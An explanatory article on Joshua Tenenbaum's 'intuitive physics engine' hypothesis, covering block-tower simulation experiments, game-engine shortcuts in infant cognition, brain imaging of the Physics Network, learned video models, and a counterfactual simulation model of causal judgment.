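# Joshua Tenenbaum's intuitive physics engine and the "game engine in the head" hypothesis

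## The intuitive physics engine and the block-tower experiments

Intuitive physics is the everyday, untaught sense of how objects and materials will behave, for example that a cup near the edge of a table may fall or that honey pours more slowly than water. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleagues hold that this sense rests on mental simulation. Someone who looks at a stack of dishes, they argue, builds an internal model of the scene and moves it step by step through possible states, much as video game software works out where a thrown crate will land. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, named the proposed mechanism the intuitive physics engine (IPE), built a computer model of it, and compared the model with people's judgments about towers of blocks. Ullman,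 Spelke and colleagues (2017), in *Mind Games*, extended the comparison with video games and applied it to infants. Tenenbaum and the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg also used simulation to explain how people judge causes. Early critics of the proposal included Davis and Marcus (2015), who argued in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* that simulation makes up at most a small part of physical reasoning.

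### Models in the head, and errors on paper

The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) put forward the basic idea in *The Nature of Explanation*. He proposed that thought provides a "small-scale model" of outside events, so that an engineer can test a bridge in the mind before anyone sends a train over it. He divided reasoning into three stages. A person translates an outside process into symbols, works on those symbols to reach others, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers that combines oscillations of different frequencies so that its output rises and falls with the water at a given place. The machine looks nothing like the sea, but Craik required only that a model work like the original in the respects that mattered at the moment. He added that any such model must break down somewhere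 because it is not the same thing as what it imitates.

Psychologists later found many breakdowns. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects. In the best-known problem, a ball leaves a curved tube and travels in a straight line because nothing bends its path any longer. Over half of the students, including many who had taken physics courses, showed striking misconceptions on at least one problem, and many believed that an object would keep curving with no force acting on it. Psychologists explained the curved drawings by proposing that people hold an "impetus" theory, in which a moving object carries its manner of motion with it.

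The finding depends on how the experimenter asks. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, showed adults possible paths for the ball, some as still pictures and some in motion, and the adults chose the correct path more often when they saw it move. Battaglia and colleagues also point out that most subjects in the early studies typically answered correctly, which is compatible with McCloskey's figure because each student drew several paths. Kevin Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, suspect that diagrams and requests for explanations prompt a separate, more abstract kind of reasoning. That may be right, but the explanation needs its own evidence, since it conveniently protects the simulation theory from the data that fit it least.

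Collisions produced a different set of puzzles. When one object strikes another head-on, the ratio of their masses follows from the velocities alone:

$$\frac{m_a}{m_b} = \frac{u_b - v_b}{v_a - u_a}$$

Here *u* is an object's velocity before the collision and *v* is its velocity afterwards, so the object whose velocity changes less is heavier. People who watch such collisions on a screen tend to judge the object that was moving first to be heavier, even when it is lighter. They are also less accurate when the collision is less bouncy, although bounciness does not appear in the equation. Many researchers concluded that people use heuristics, which are simple rules for judging mass from a visible feature without simulating the collision, such as "whichever moves faster afterwards is lighter".

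Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013), in *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*, showed that an observer who applies Newton's laws can make the same errors if it sees the velocities imprecisely. Their ideal observer uses Bayes' rule to weigh every possible state of the world by how probable it was beforehand and how well it fits the imprecise velocities. A dull collision changes both velocities less than a bouncy one, so the same imprecision hides more of the difference between the objects. If the observer also expects things to move slowly, it will be biased toward calling the moving object heavier. Psychologists call such models "noisy Newton" because they apply Newton's laws to uncertain perceptions. By 2013 the approach had worked well for one or two simple objects, a much simpler case than everyday scenes such as a cluttered workbench or a sink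 full of dishes.

### What happens in one time step

A collapsing tower has no one-line solution like the equation above. Smith and colleagues note that even the motion of three colliding objects cannot be calculated exactly. Engineers and game programmers instead use a physics engine, software that computes how objects move and collide by updating a scene in small time steps. The program starts with a complete description of the scene at time *T* and applies a fixed rule to get a complete description at *T* + Δ, where Δ is a small fraction of a second. It then applies the same rule to the new description, and so on.

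Battaglia and colleagues used the Open Dynamics Engine (ODE), a free program for simulating rigid objects. *Open Dynamics Engine v0.5 User Guide* (2004), by the program's developer, Russell Smith, describes the cycle it repeats at each time step. The program adds up the forces on each body and checks which bodies touch or overlap. For every point of contact, it records the position, the direction perpendicular to the surface, and the depth of the overlap, and it creates a temporary "contact joint" with information about friction and bounciness. It then calculates the forces that keep the bodies from passing through one another, capping friction in proportion to the force that presses the surfaces together. Finally, it updates the bodies' motion. In the simplest version of this stage, each body's velocity changes by force divided by mass, times the length of the time step, Δ, and its position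 changes by velocity times Δ. Rotation is updated similarly. The program then discards the contact joints and begins the next step.

These steps are very small. In *Internal physics models guide probabilistic judgments about object dynamics*, a forerunner of the 2013 study, Hamrick, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2011) ran ODE at 1,500 steps per second for two simulated seconds, so each run of a tower took 3,000 rounds of contact-checking.

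Smith puts speed and stability ahead of accuracy in ODE and advises against using it for quantitative engineering, which suits a theory about rough everyday prediction. Davis and Marcus object that the engine in the 2013 model is still not approximate in the way the theory requires of the human one. Their objection is reasonable, and Battaglia and colleagues nearly concede it. They chose ODE as a simple general-purpose tool and expect people to use approximations that need much less computation.

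### From a scene to a judgment

The 2013 model begins with a list of objects in three-dimensional space, much like an architect's computer design file. It includes each block's shape, position and mass, along with properties such as friction. Battaglia and colleagues took the true scene from the computer that had drawn it and added random error to represent the imprecision of human perception, rather than modeling vision itself.

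Three parameters control the model's uncertainty. The first, σ, is the observer's uncertainty about each block's position, expressed as a standard deviation relative to the block's shorter side. The second, φ, is the size of unseen forces that might disturb the scene, such as a breeze or a bump. The third, μ, is the relative mass of heavy and light blocks, which the observer cannot see directly.

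The model then makes random draws. Each draw gives one possible version of the tower, with the blocks slightly displaced and perhaps a slight push, and ODE runs that version forward. Running a simulation many times with randomly varied inputs and reading probabilities off the results goes by the name of Monte Carlo simulation. The last stage is a readout suited to the question. In symbols, adapted from Hamrick and colleagues,

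$$\text{judgment} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\left(S_0^{(i)},\, S_T^{(i)}\right)$$

where $S_0^{(i)}$ is the *i*-th draw of the starting scene, $S_T^{(i)}$ is the scene that the engine computes from it after time *T*, and *f* is the readout. A different question needs a different *f*, while the simulations stay as they are. In this model the randomness enters only at the start, through the positions and the push. Smith and Vul (2013), in *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics*, who asked people to predict the path of a moving object that passed out of sight and bounced, found that they also had to add noise to the motion itself.

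A simplified example shows how σ can make a stable tower seem likely to fall. Suppose a block's centre of mass lies 0.1 of a short side inside the edge that supports it, so the block stays put. Let σ be 0.2, and let the blur move only this block, toward or away from the edge. The block tips whenever a draw shifts it outward by more than 0.1, or half a standard deviation, which happens in about 31% of draws from a normal distribution. Now take a tower of ten blocks with nine such joints, and treat the joints as independent. The chance that all nine hold is 0.69 to the ninth power, or about 4%, so the tower seems about 96% likely to fall, whereas it would seem certain to stand if σ were zero. If every margin were 0.4 instead of 0.1, a joint would fail in only 2.3% of draws and the tower would seem about 19% likely to fall.

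Real joints are not independent, since a displaced block changes the load on everything beneath it. Battaglia and colleagues also used a different measure for the question "Will this tower fall?", the average share of blocks that fall across the runs. A ten-block tower that loses only its top block in every run therefore scores 10%, whereas the simplified calculation would give it 100%.

### The five experiments

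In the first experiment, 13 people rated 60 randomly stacked ten-block towers on a seven-point scale. They saw each tower six times, and after each answer they saw how gravity affected it. For the 2011 study, Hamrick and colleagues had made such towers with a program that added blocks one at a time. Each block rested stably on those already there, though later blocks could still make the tower fall. A camera circled the tower for about three seconds before a screen hid it.

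People's answers agreed with ground-truth physics, meaning a simulation with exact inputs and no uncertainty, only 66% of the time. (The 2011 group also scored 66%, on a set where calling every tower stable would have scored 55%.) But their errors followed a pattern that the model shared. Across the 60 towers, the average human judgment correlated at 0.92 with the model when σ and φ were both 0.2, and at only 0.64 with ground-truth physics. A σ of 0.2 means a typical position error of a fifth of the block's short side, or 4 centimetres on blocks of the size used in 2011, and a φ of 0.2 is on the scale of a light tap. Battaglia and colleagues chose both values because they best fitted these same judgments, so the 0.92 is partly a result of fitting. They also found that neighbouring values did nearly as well, because blurring the positions and nudging the blocks have similar effects. The data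 therefore do not show how much of people's uncertainty comes from misperceiving positions and how much from imagined forces on the blocks.

One tower in the set stands, but so delicately that almost any small displacement would bring it down. People rated it among the least stable, and so did the model, because nearly all of its blurred copies of the tower collapsed. Exact physics correctly predicts that the tower stands. Battaglia and colleagues see the same effect in stone balancing, where a pile of rocks looks impossible because most piles resembling it would fall. The illusion is strong evidence against exact physics in the head, but weaker evidence for simulation, since a rule such as "ragged towers fall" could produce the same error.

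In the second experiment, ten people judged which direction each tower would fall. The model's answer was the angle of the average final position of the fallen blocks. The average human answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of the towers, compared with 25% expected by chance. The correlation with human answers, calculated in a form suited to angles, was 0.80 for the model and 0.61 for ground-truth physics. This is in some ways a better test than the first, because σ and φ kept their earlier values instead of being fitted to the new answers.

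In the third and fourth experiments, Battaglia and colleagues asked the same two questions about towers with blocks of two colours, one ten times as heavy as the other. They built the towers in pairs with identical geometry and changed only which blocks were heavy. A rule based on shape alone would give the same answer for both towers in a pair, but people's judgments differed. With a fitted mass ratio (μ) of 8, the model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.80 for whether the tower would fall and 0.78 for the direction. For a version that treated all blocks as equally heavy, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.41. The differences in the model's predictions between the two towers of a pair also correlated with the differences in people's judgments, at 0.73 for falling and 0.50 for direction. Using the true ratio of 10 instead of 8 made almost no difference.

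The fifth experiment used red and yellow blocks on a table instead of towers. Ten people imagined a bump hard enough to knock at least one block to the floor and judged which colour would be more likely to fall off. Battaglia and colleagues combined 12 arrangements of blocks with five tables, four of which had low obstacles fixed to two of their edges, to make 60 scenes. In one condition an arrow showed where the bump would come from; in the other, people had to allow for every direction. The modellers kept σ at 0.2 and raised φ to a range that matched the bumps people had seen in practice trials. The model's fit to people's judgments was 0.89 without the arrow and 0.86 with it. Leaving the obstacles out of the model reduced these fits to 0.68 and 0.64. Leaving out the arrow's direction reduced the fit only from 0.86 to 0.82, a difference that chance could easily produce. The experiment is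 therefore good evidence that people simulated the obstacles but weaker evidence that they simulated the particular direction of the bump, although the model did partly predict how judgments shifted when the arrow moved (0.64).

### Rules of thumb as a rival

People could have judged the towers by a simple visual rule such as height, since tall towers do tend to fall, but in the 2011 study, Hamrick and colleagues found that a simulation model matched people's judgments more closely. The model correlated with judgments of stability at 0.89, compared with 0.77 for height alone, 0.43 for top-heaviness and 0.22 for sideways lean. Height still correlated with people's answers at 0.52 after the researchers statistically removed the model's contribution, so it had some influence of its own.

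They then tested nine people on 108 towers of exactly the same height, so height could no longer predict which towers would fall. The model still correlated with people's judgments at 0.76. Oddly, exact physics, which leaves out the blur that mattered so much elsewhere, did almost as well, at 0.73.

In the 2013 study, Battaglia and colleagues strengthened the rival model by letting it learn the best combination of geometric features, such as the number, positions and heights of the blocks. It still fitted people's judgments less well than the simulation model in every experiment, sometimes much less well. It also needed a new combination of features for each task, while the simulation model needed only a new way of reading answers from its simulations. This is their best argument, but it counts only against the features they tried, and they acknowledge that memory and learned features may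 play some part. They put their stimuli and data online and invited others to build a stronger competitor.

### How many simulations, and how much a fit can prove

A person glancing at a tower presumably cannot simulate it a thousand times, as a computer can. Battaglia and colleagues estimated how many simulations people run from the variability in their answers. The fewer simulations a person averages, the more their answers should vary when they see the same tower again. For an outcome that happens in half of simulations, an average of five has a standard deviation of 0.22, and an average of a hundred has one of 0.05. The variability in the experiments matched roughly three to seven simulations per judgment, and versions of the model limited to so few simulations still came close to the full model. The estimate assumes that people are simulating at all. It would also be too low if variability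 caused by lapses of attention were counted as sampling noise.

The groups were small, between 9 and 13 people in the experiments whose sizes appear above, but the averages are reliable. In the first experiment, each tower's average came from 78 judgments, and these averages correlated at 0.95 with those of ten new people who never saw the outcomes. The high correlation also indicates that feedback had taught people little. However, groups this small are not enough to show how much individuals differ. If half of a group simulated and the other half judged by height, the averages would blend the two and could still fit a simulation model fairly well. The 2011 volunteers also came from a subject pool at MIT, so they did not represent people in general.

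A correlation of 0.92 means that the model accounts for about 85% of the variation in average judgments from one tower to the next. People's answers could still be consistently higher or lower than the model's, or more or less spread out, because a correlation does not measure those differences. The remaining variation is not all noise. Hamrick and colleagues observed that people predicted one another better than the model predicted them, and concluded that people's judgments have some systematic structure that the model lacks.

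The harder problem is that different mechanisms can give the same answers. Davis and Marcus give the example of a pendulum whose string is cut in mid-swing. A physics engine computes the bob's path through thousands of small updates, while a formula gives the same path in one step. People's predictions of where the bob will land therefore can't show which method they used. Response times or other traces of the process might, but the 2013 experiments relied on the judgments themselves. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) raises a similar possibility for rules: a core set of them could be nearly as flexible as simulation, provided they described general physical behaviour and were not specific to towers or tables, as the features that performed worse than the model in 2013 were.

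## Game-engine shortcuts, infants, the brain and learned alternatives

Two mechanisms that give the same correct answers may still make different errors, so people's errors can help show which one they use. In *Mind Games*, Ullman and colleagues look for the errors that a game engine would make. A game engine is the software that runs a video game. It combines a physics engine with graphics and has to work out each moment's motion before the next picture is due, so programmers leave out whatever players are unlikely to notice. Ullman and colleagues argue that the mind has a similar job, because it must predict the next second or two faster than events unfold and on very little power, so it may have arrived at similar shortcuts. The 2013 model did not specify which shortcuts people take.

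Game engines are also useful to psychologists because people write them for other people, so a trick that turns up in many games is one that human players accept as real motion. The shortcuts in a simulation of galaxy formation don't have to look real to people, and the simulation can run far slower than real time. Ullman and colleagues do not claim that every part of a game engine has a counterpart in the mind. This caution is sensible, but it makes the proposal hard to refute, because if no finding matches a particular trick, its defenders can say that the mind doesn't use that one.

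### Walls that never move and objects that sleep

One shortcut is to label parts of the scene as static. The engine never calculates forces on a static wall or floor, and often stores no mass for it. A boulder at rest is still dynamic, because a force could move it. Infants seem to make a similar distinction. When three-month-olds see a hand lift the top of an object made of two different-looking parts, they expect the bottom part to rise too, but not the floor. People also treat walls as fixed when they are not. Adults and young children in a three-sided room with moving walls shift their posture and may lose their balance, apparently because they mistake the walls' motion for their own.

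Another shortcut is to mark dynamic objects at rest as sleeping and stop calculating their motion. If ball A rolls into a sleeping ball B, the engine detects the contact, wakes B and calculates both new velocities. If A is now barely moving, the engine waits several steps before it sets A's speed to zero and puts it to sleep. Under Newton's laws the collision is symmetric, since each ball pushes equally hard on the other. But in the engine, B changes state at the moment of contact, while A changes state later or not at all. Ullman and colleagues connect this asymmetry with the fact that people who watch such a collision usually see A making B move, not B making A stop.

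They explain a finding about partly hidden objects in a similar way. If a screen covers the middle of an object, young infants see the two visible ends as one thing when the ends move together, but not when both are still. To a physicist the cases are alike, because the ends share a velocity in both, even if it is zero. A game engine can ignore objects at rest, but when two patches move identically, it saves computation by treating them as one object.

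Most of these pairings fit a new explanation to an old result, and some of the results have simpler explanations. Shared motion is much better evidence of a single object than shared stillness, because two things rarely move in exactly the same way by chance, while nearly everything in a room is at rest. An infant sensitive to that evidence would behave the same way without putting resting objects to sleep as a game engine does.

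### Ducks, trucks and rough bodies

Game engines represent an object in two ways: a shape, which is a detailed surface for display, and a body, which is a rough solid for computing motion. A rubber duck may have a bill and a curved tail on the screen while the engine checks for collisions using a plain box around it.

Ullman and colleagues use this division to explain the results of an experiment in Xu and Carey's *Infants' metaphysics* (1996). A toy duck and a toy truck appear in turn from opposite sides of a wide screen and go back behind it. The experimenter then removes the screen to reveal either one toy or two. One-year-olds are surprised to see only one, but ten-month-olds are not, even though they can easily tell a duck from a truck when both are in view. A general failure to track hidden objects cannot explain this, because even four-month-olds expect two objects if the toys come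 out from behind two separate screens with a gap between them.

The proposed explanation is that younger infants track the toys by their bodies, and a toy duck and a toy truck have nearly the same body. If so, infants should notice a swap between a duck and a long spiky snake, or between a solid object and something runny. Zosh and Feigenson (2012), in *Memory load affects object individuation in 18-month-old infants*, found that infants with a lot to remember noticed when a toy duck turned into goo, but not when a toy car turned into a shoe. Swapping the duck for a snake would be a cleaner test, because goo differs from a duck in material as well as outline. The proposal also needs to explain what changes around the first birthday, when infants begin to expect both the duck and the truck.

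Rough approximations of objects' shapes may also play a part in how infants learn about support. At first infants expect a block to stay up if it touches its support anywhere. Later they expect this only if the block rests on top, and then only if enough of its base is on the support. They start to take the block's shape into account at about 12.5 months. Before that age they expect an L-shaped block to stay up even when most of its weight hangs over the edge.

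A simplified example shows how a box could produce this mistake. An L is made of seven equal squares, four in a row along the bottom and three more stacked on the right-hand end. Its centre of mass is about 2.6 squares from the left, while that of a solid box around the whole L is 2 squares from the left. If a table supports only the leftmost 2.3 squares of the bottom row, the real L tips over but the box stays put.

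Psychologists had explained the sequence as a series of rules, such as "if less than half the base is on the support, it will fall". Ullman and colleagues suggest that infants could be simulating all along, but with mistaken assumptions. A five-month-old might assume that stacked objects are held together by a joint, which game engines also use to attach objects. An older infant might no longer assume the joint but still use the box. Both accounts fit the ages at which infants improve. The simulation account would have the advantage if it predicted mistakes that the rules did not, for instance with blocks whose boxes are misleading in unusual ways.

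The roly-poly, a round-bottomed toy that rights itself when pushed over, poses a similar problem for adults. A weight hidden in its base makes its centre of mass very low, and tilting the toy raises that centre. A physics engine that has the toy's true weight distribution predicts that it will right itself. If the engine instead treats the toy as a simple solid of uniform density, the centre of mass is higher and the engine predicts that the toy will stay down, as people expect. Any theory can explain why people are surprised at first, since they cannot see the weight. The illusion is more useful as evidence if the toy still looks wrong to someone who knows about the weight. Ullman and colleagues hold that physical illusions typically persist in this way.

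In *An approximate representation of objects underlies physical reasoning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether adults represent objects as rough bodies. They showed 178 people 96 videos in which one irregular polygon moved toward another. The stationary polygon disappeared partway through, and people pressed a key when they thought the two had met. The videos came in pairs with the same motion and collision time, but the moving polygon headed into a hollow in one video and toward a side that bulged outward in the other. People pressed earlier for the hollow, as if something partly filled it. Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning*, re-analysed the data and put the average difference at 31 milliseconds, with a 95% confidence interval of 23 to 40. In a separate test by Li's group, 50 people were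 worse at noticing a small triangle added inside a hollow than one of equal area added to a bulge.

The effect is reliable but small. Gizdov and colleagues calculated that the difference would be 413 milliseconds larger if people filled every hollow completely, like a rubber band stretched around the outline. That would make it about 444 milliseconds, 14 times what people showed. The bodies in adults' mental simulations must therefore follow the outline much more closely than the box that would explain infants' mistakes with the L. We can't tell from an average whether everyone fills each hollow slightly or people occasionally fill one completely.

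### The Physics Network

If people run something like a physics engine, parts of the brain might respond more to a question about physics than to an equally hard question about the same scene. Fischer, Mikhael and colleagues (2016), in *Functional neuroanatomy of intuitive physical inference*, tested this with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Twelve people watched videos of unstable block towers. Sometimes they judged which side of the floor most of the blocks would land on, and sometimes whether the tower had more blue or yellow blocks. Eleven regions responded at least twice as strongly to the question about falling as to the question about color.

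Unlike the question about colours, that question also required people to imagine the future. In a second experiment, the same people therefore watched two dots that either bounced like billiard balls or moved as if interacting socially. One dot then became invisible for two seconds, and people had to predict its path in both cases. Five of the 11 regions, in the frontal and parietal lobes, responded more to the physical motion. Researchers now call these regions the Physics Network.

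Activity rose while people watched the dots bounce but did not rise appreciably when one dot vanished and they had to work out where it was going, which is awkward for the simulation account. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the regions may generate expectations automatically during viewing. They also looked at data from 65 people who had watched short clips with no task. Five regions that largely overlapped with the earlier ones responded most to clips of objects, which other people had rated highest for physical content, and least to clips of faces. This supports automatic processing of physical scenes, though not necessarily simulation.

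In *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* (2022), Pramod, Cohen and colleagues, including Tenenbaum and the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, tested whether the brain represents stability in a similar way for objects and people. They showed 13 people photographs of objects and people in stable or precarious positions, and of people with dangerous or harmless animals. Participants only had to spot repeated pictures, not judge stability. In the Physics Network, the pattern of activity that distinguished stable from precarious objects also distinguished stable from precarious people. It did not distinguish people with dangerous animals from people with harmless ones, so it was not simply a response to danger. *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain* had earlier reported patterns of activity for an object's mass that held across different scenes.

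Activity in the visual regions that recognise objects distinguished stable from precarious scenes within each kind of photograph, but the patterns did not carry over from objects to people. Pramod and colleagues found the same limit in an artificial network trained to recognise objects. A simple classifier using the network's internal features was right 75% of the time for objects and 71% for people, but it fell to about chance when trained on one kind of picture and tested on the other. The Physics Network also responded more strongly to precarious scenes, as expected if there is more to simulate when something is about to fall. Pramod and colleagues call that result preliminary evidence for simulation and leave open whether a network trained extensively on stability could learn a representation of it that generalises.

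Pramod, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2025) reported in *Decoding predicted future states from the brain's "physics engine"* that activity in the network carries information about what is about to happen. For *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Bougou, Pramod and colleagues (2026) recorded from electrodes in the parietal part of the network in two paralysed men. One of the men watched videos adapted from the 2025 study, in which a cylinder rolled toward a bowl or a cube flew toward a mug, and either hit it or missed. Starting about 400 milliseconds before contact, average firing was higher for hits than for misses. A decoder trained to tell hits from misses with the rolling cylinder also worked for the flying cube 300 milliseconds before contact, and one trained on the cube worked for the cylinder 400 milliseconds before contact.

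Those recordings come from a patch of one man's brain four millimetres square. They are good evidence of prediction, but Bougou and colleagues leave open whether the cells predict through step-by-step updates. Cells that had only learned which approaches end in a hit would also respond before the collision.

The same regions also do other work. In 2016, Fischer and colleagues found that about 45% of the physics-responsive brain tissue they had identified also responded to harder versions of both a spatial and a verbal memory test. This is typical of the multiple demand system, a network that helps with many kinds of difficult problems. The researchers compared the regions to a computer's graphics chip, which can run a physics engine without being reserved for physics. Fischer and Bradford Mahon (2022) proposed a narrower reading, that the physics-responsive regions predict how a person's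 own actions will change the world. This would explain why they overlap with regions for planning actions and using tools.

More recent work favours at least a partial separation between the intuitive physics network and the multiple demand system. Pramod, Hutchinson and Kanwisher (2025), in *Intuitive physical and domain-general reasoning are dissociable in the human brain*, scanned 20 people in a pre-registered study and reached the conclusion in their title. At the Vision Sciences Society's 2026 symposium *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines*, Pramod argued from anatomy, function and connectivity that the two networks are at least partly distinct. Behavioural evidence gives this view some independent support. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* found that people who did well on one physical task tended to do well on others, and differences in spatial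 ability or working memory did not account for this.

### Built in or learned

A network devoted to physics could come from evolution, experience or both. Ullman and colleagues say their hypothesis does not specify how people acquire the engine's knowledge. They doubt that infants start with a complete engine, because infants take months or years to acquire many basic physical notions. They suggest instead that evolution could supply a general architecture, with objects and something like forces, and that infants then "program" this architecture through experience.

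Tenenbaum (2026) takes a firmer position in *Language Is Not All You Need*. He writes that the capacity to model a changing world is a core function that brains have from the start, and does not simply emerge from learning to predict patterns in images, speech or other sensory data. One of his examples is the mouse, which has a brain about a thousand times smaller than a human one and no massive body of training data, yet learns to move around and handle objects in new situations. This is good evidence that brains do not start out blank, but weaker evidence that they start with a physics engine, since evolution might instead have given mice a way of learning that builds one quickly.

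The best evidence on the other side comes from artificial networks that acquire some physical expectations by learning to predict patterns in video. Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, studied Meta's network V-JEPA. It is trained on ordinary videos with parts missing, and learns to predict an abstract summary of those parts instead of their exact pixels. Nobody gives it a list of objects or a set of physical laws. Using a method from infant research, Garrido's group showed the network possible events and matching impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen, and measured which it predicted less well. V-JEPA's errors were larger for the impossible events in tests of several basic principles, including the principle that hidden objects continue to exist. Networks that predicted pixels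 performed much closer to chance. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on only a week's worth of different video, less than the time a three-month-old has been awake, beat chance.

They may be limited. In *IntPhys 2* (2025), Bordes, Garrido and colleagues tested similar principles in more complex computer-generated scenes. Most models scored about 50%, which is chance, while people were almost always right. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show a limit on what networks can learn from video.

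A learned model could also score highly without making predictions the way people do. Ullman and colleagues discuss PhysNet, a Facebook network that trained on many thousands of pictures of block towers and became better than people at judging whether new towers would fall. It was a poor model of human prediction, though, because it did badly on towers with more blocks than those in its training set and lacked certain asymmetries in judgment that people and simulation models share. The same concern applies to V-JEPA, since a model could register that an object should not vanish without misjudging the same towers that people misjudge.

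Gizdov and colleagues made that sort of comparison for rough bodies. They trained 16 versions of four kinds of vision model to pick out polygons from a background, then tested them on the collision videos from 2023. The models filled the hollows too much early in training and too little by the end. In between, every version passed through the human value of 31 milliseconds. The best came within 5 to 8 milliseconds of it when the researchers chose the stopping point using half of the participants and tested it on the other half. An earlier, smaller version of the study, *Towards aligned body representations in vision models* (2026), had linked human-like bodies to small models. The larger study found that big models pass through the same stage, but sooner.

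Passing through the human value is weak evidence by itself, because any measure that gradually falls from above that value to below it must cross it. The pattern of errors is more informative. At the stage that matched people best, the models had already sharpened the outward corners, but the hollows were still partly filled in. Like people, the models were worse at detecting a small addition inside a hollow than on a bulge. This suggests that rough bodies can arise in a general visual system without anyone designing them. But the models learned only outlines, from training pictures that came with the correct answers, and the researchers supplied the true speeds and calculated when the outlines would touch. The study is therefore relevant to where bodies might come from, but it offers little evidence about whether people simulate their motion.

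A network could also learn to simulate. Recurrent networks carry information forward over time, so they can keep updating an estimate of something no longer visible. *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables* reports that networks which explicitly track hidden quantities can mimic behaviour in a physical prediction task. If people worked like that, Tenenbaum would be largely right about how they predict but could still be wrong about how much of the ability is innate.

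## Judging causes by simulating what would have happened

A person who can mentally simulate a scene to predict what will happen could also change something in the scene and run the simulation again. Tobias Gerstenberg, Tenenbaum and their colleagues think people do this when they judge causes. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) propose that people compare what happened with simulations of what would have happened had something been different. These simulated alternatives are called counterfactuals, and the theory is called the counterfactual simulation model (CSM).

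### Dependence and process

Philosophers have two main accounts of what makes something a cause. Suppose Billy throws a stone and shatters a bottle. His throw is the cause under a dependence theory because the bottle would not have shattered without it, and under a process theory because the stone passed force to the bottle.

The two accounts differ in harder cases. Suppose Billy's and Suzy's stones hit the bottle at the same instant, and either stone alone would have broken it. If either of them had not thrown, the bottle would still have shattered, so on a simple dependence theory neither throw was a cause, which seems wrong. Process theories count both throws as causes, since both stones passed on force. They have more trouble with a neighbour who forgets to water the plants, because forgetting passes nothing to the plants.

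Experiments have supported both mechanism and dependence accounts of how people judge causes. Shultz (1982) found that adults and children cared more about a plausible mechanism than about dependence. Chang (2009) showed people a toy train that knocked down a house of cards after someone either pushed the train or opened a gate in front of it. People judged the two actions alike, even though only pushing transmits force. Their answers depended mainly on whether a second train would have knocked the cards down anyway.

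The counterfactual simulation model (CSM) draws on both views. In this theory, people use their understanding of how objects push one another to work out whether the outcome depended on the candidate cause.

### Four tests for a cause

Suppose billiard ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. To judge whether A caused this, an observer removes A from a mental model of the scene, simulates where B would have gone, and compares that with what happened. The simulation is noisy, with B's direction shifting by a small random angle at every time step from the moment the balls would have collided.

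The first test is for a whether-cause:

$$P_{\text{whether}}(C \to e) = P\left(e' \neq e \mid S,\ \text{remove}(C)\right)$$

Here *C* is the candidate cause, *S* is everything that happened in the scene, *e* is the actual outcome and *e′* is the simulated one. If B misses the gate in 90 of 100 simulations without A, A scores 0.9 as a whether-cause of B going through. If B actually missed, A's score for preventing a goal is the share of simulations without A in which B goes through.

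The test for a how-cause changes the candidate slightly instead of removing it:

$$P_{\text{how}}(C \to \Delta e) = P\left(\Delta e' \neq \Delta e \mid S,\ \text{change}(C)\right)$$

The symbol Δ means that the exact time and place of the outcome count as well as whether it happened. The model moves the ball's starting position by a tiny amount and checks whether the target then arrives at a different time or place. The score is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise.

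The other two tests alter the rest of the scene before applying the whether-cause test:

$$P_{\text{sufficient}}(C \to e) = P_{\text{whether}}\left(C \to e \mid \text{remove}(\text{other causes})\right)$$

$$P_{\text{robust}}(C \to e) = P_{\text{whether}}\left(C \to e \mid \text{change}(\text{other causes})\right)$$

A sufficient cause would have made the difference by itself, and a robust cause would still have made it if the other candidates had started in slightly different places. The model then adds up the scores:

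$$\text{responsibility} = \alpha + P_{\text{DM}}\left(\beta_1 P_{\text{whether}} + \beta_2 P_{\text{how}} + \beta_3 P_{\text{sufficient}} + \beta_4 P_{\text{robust}}\right)$$

$P_{\text{DM}}$ is the probability that removing the candidate would have changed the outcome in any detail, so a ball that made no difference gets only the baseline, α. The theory does not fix the weights (β), so the researchers estimate them from people's answers.

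### Why one test is not enough

Gerstenberg and colleagues showed 41 people 32 clips in which two balls might have affected whether a third, the target, went through the gate. People rated how responsible each ball was on a scale from 0 to 100. Four of the cases show what each test contributes:

- **Joint causation:** two balls hit a resting target together, and it needs both to reach the gate.
- **Overdetermination:** two balls hit the target together, but either would have been enough.
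- **Double prevention:** one ball is about to knock the target off course, and a second ball knocks the first away.
- **Preemption:** one ball knocks the target in just before another would have done so.

The table gives the ratings that follow from the model's average weights and its scores for each ball.

| Ball judged | Whether only | Whether and how | Whether, how and sufficient | People's ratings |
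|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either ball, joint causation | 69 | 72 | 66 | High |
| Either ball, overdetermination | 31 | 46 | 68 | Similarly high |
| Second ball, double prevention | 62 | 32 | 32 | Low on average, but divided |
| First ball to arrive, preemption | 40 | 53 | 75 | Close to 100 |

In overdetermination, each ball scores only 0.01 as a whether-cause, because the other would have produced the outcome alone. But each scores 1 as a how-cause and 0.99 for sufficiency. With a baseline of 11 and weights of about 29, 25 and 32 for these three scores, each ball's rating is 11 + 0.3 + 25 + 32, or about 68.

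Across all the clips, the model's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.61 using the whether-cause test alone, 0.82 with the how-cause test added, and 0.87 with sufficiency also added. The researchers left out robustness because its scores correlated at 0.93 with the whether-cause scores in these clips, so the experiment offers no separate evidence for it.

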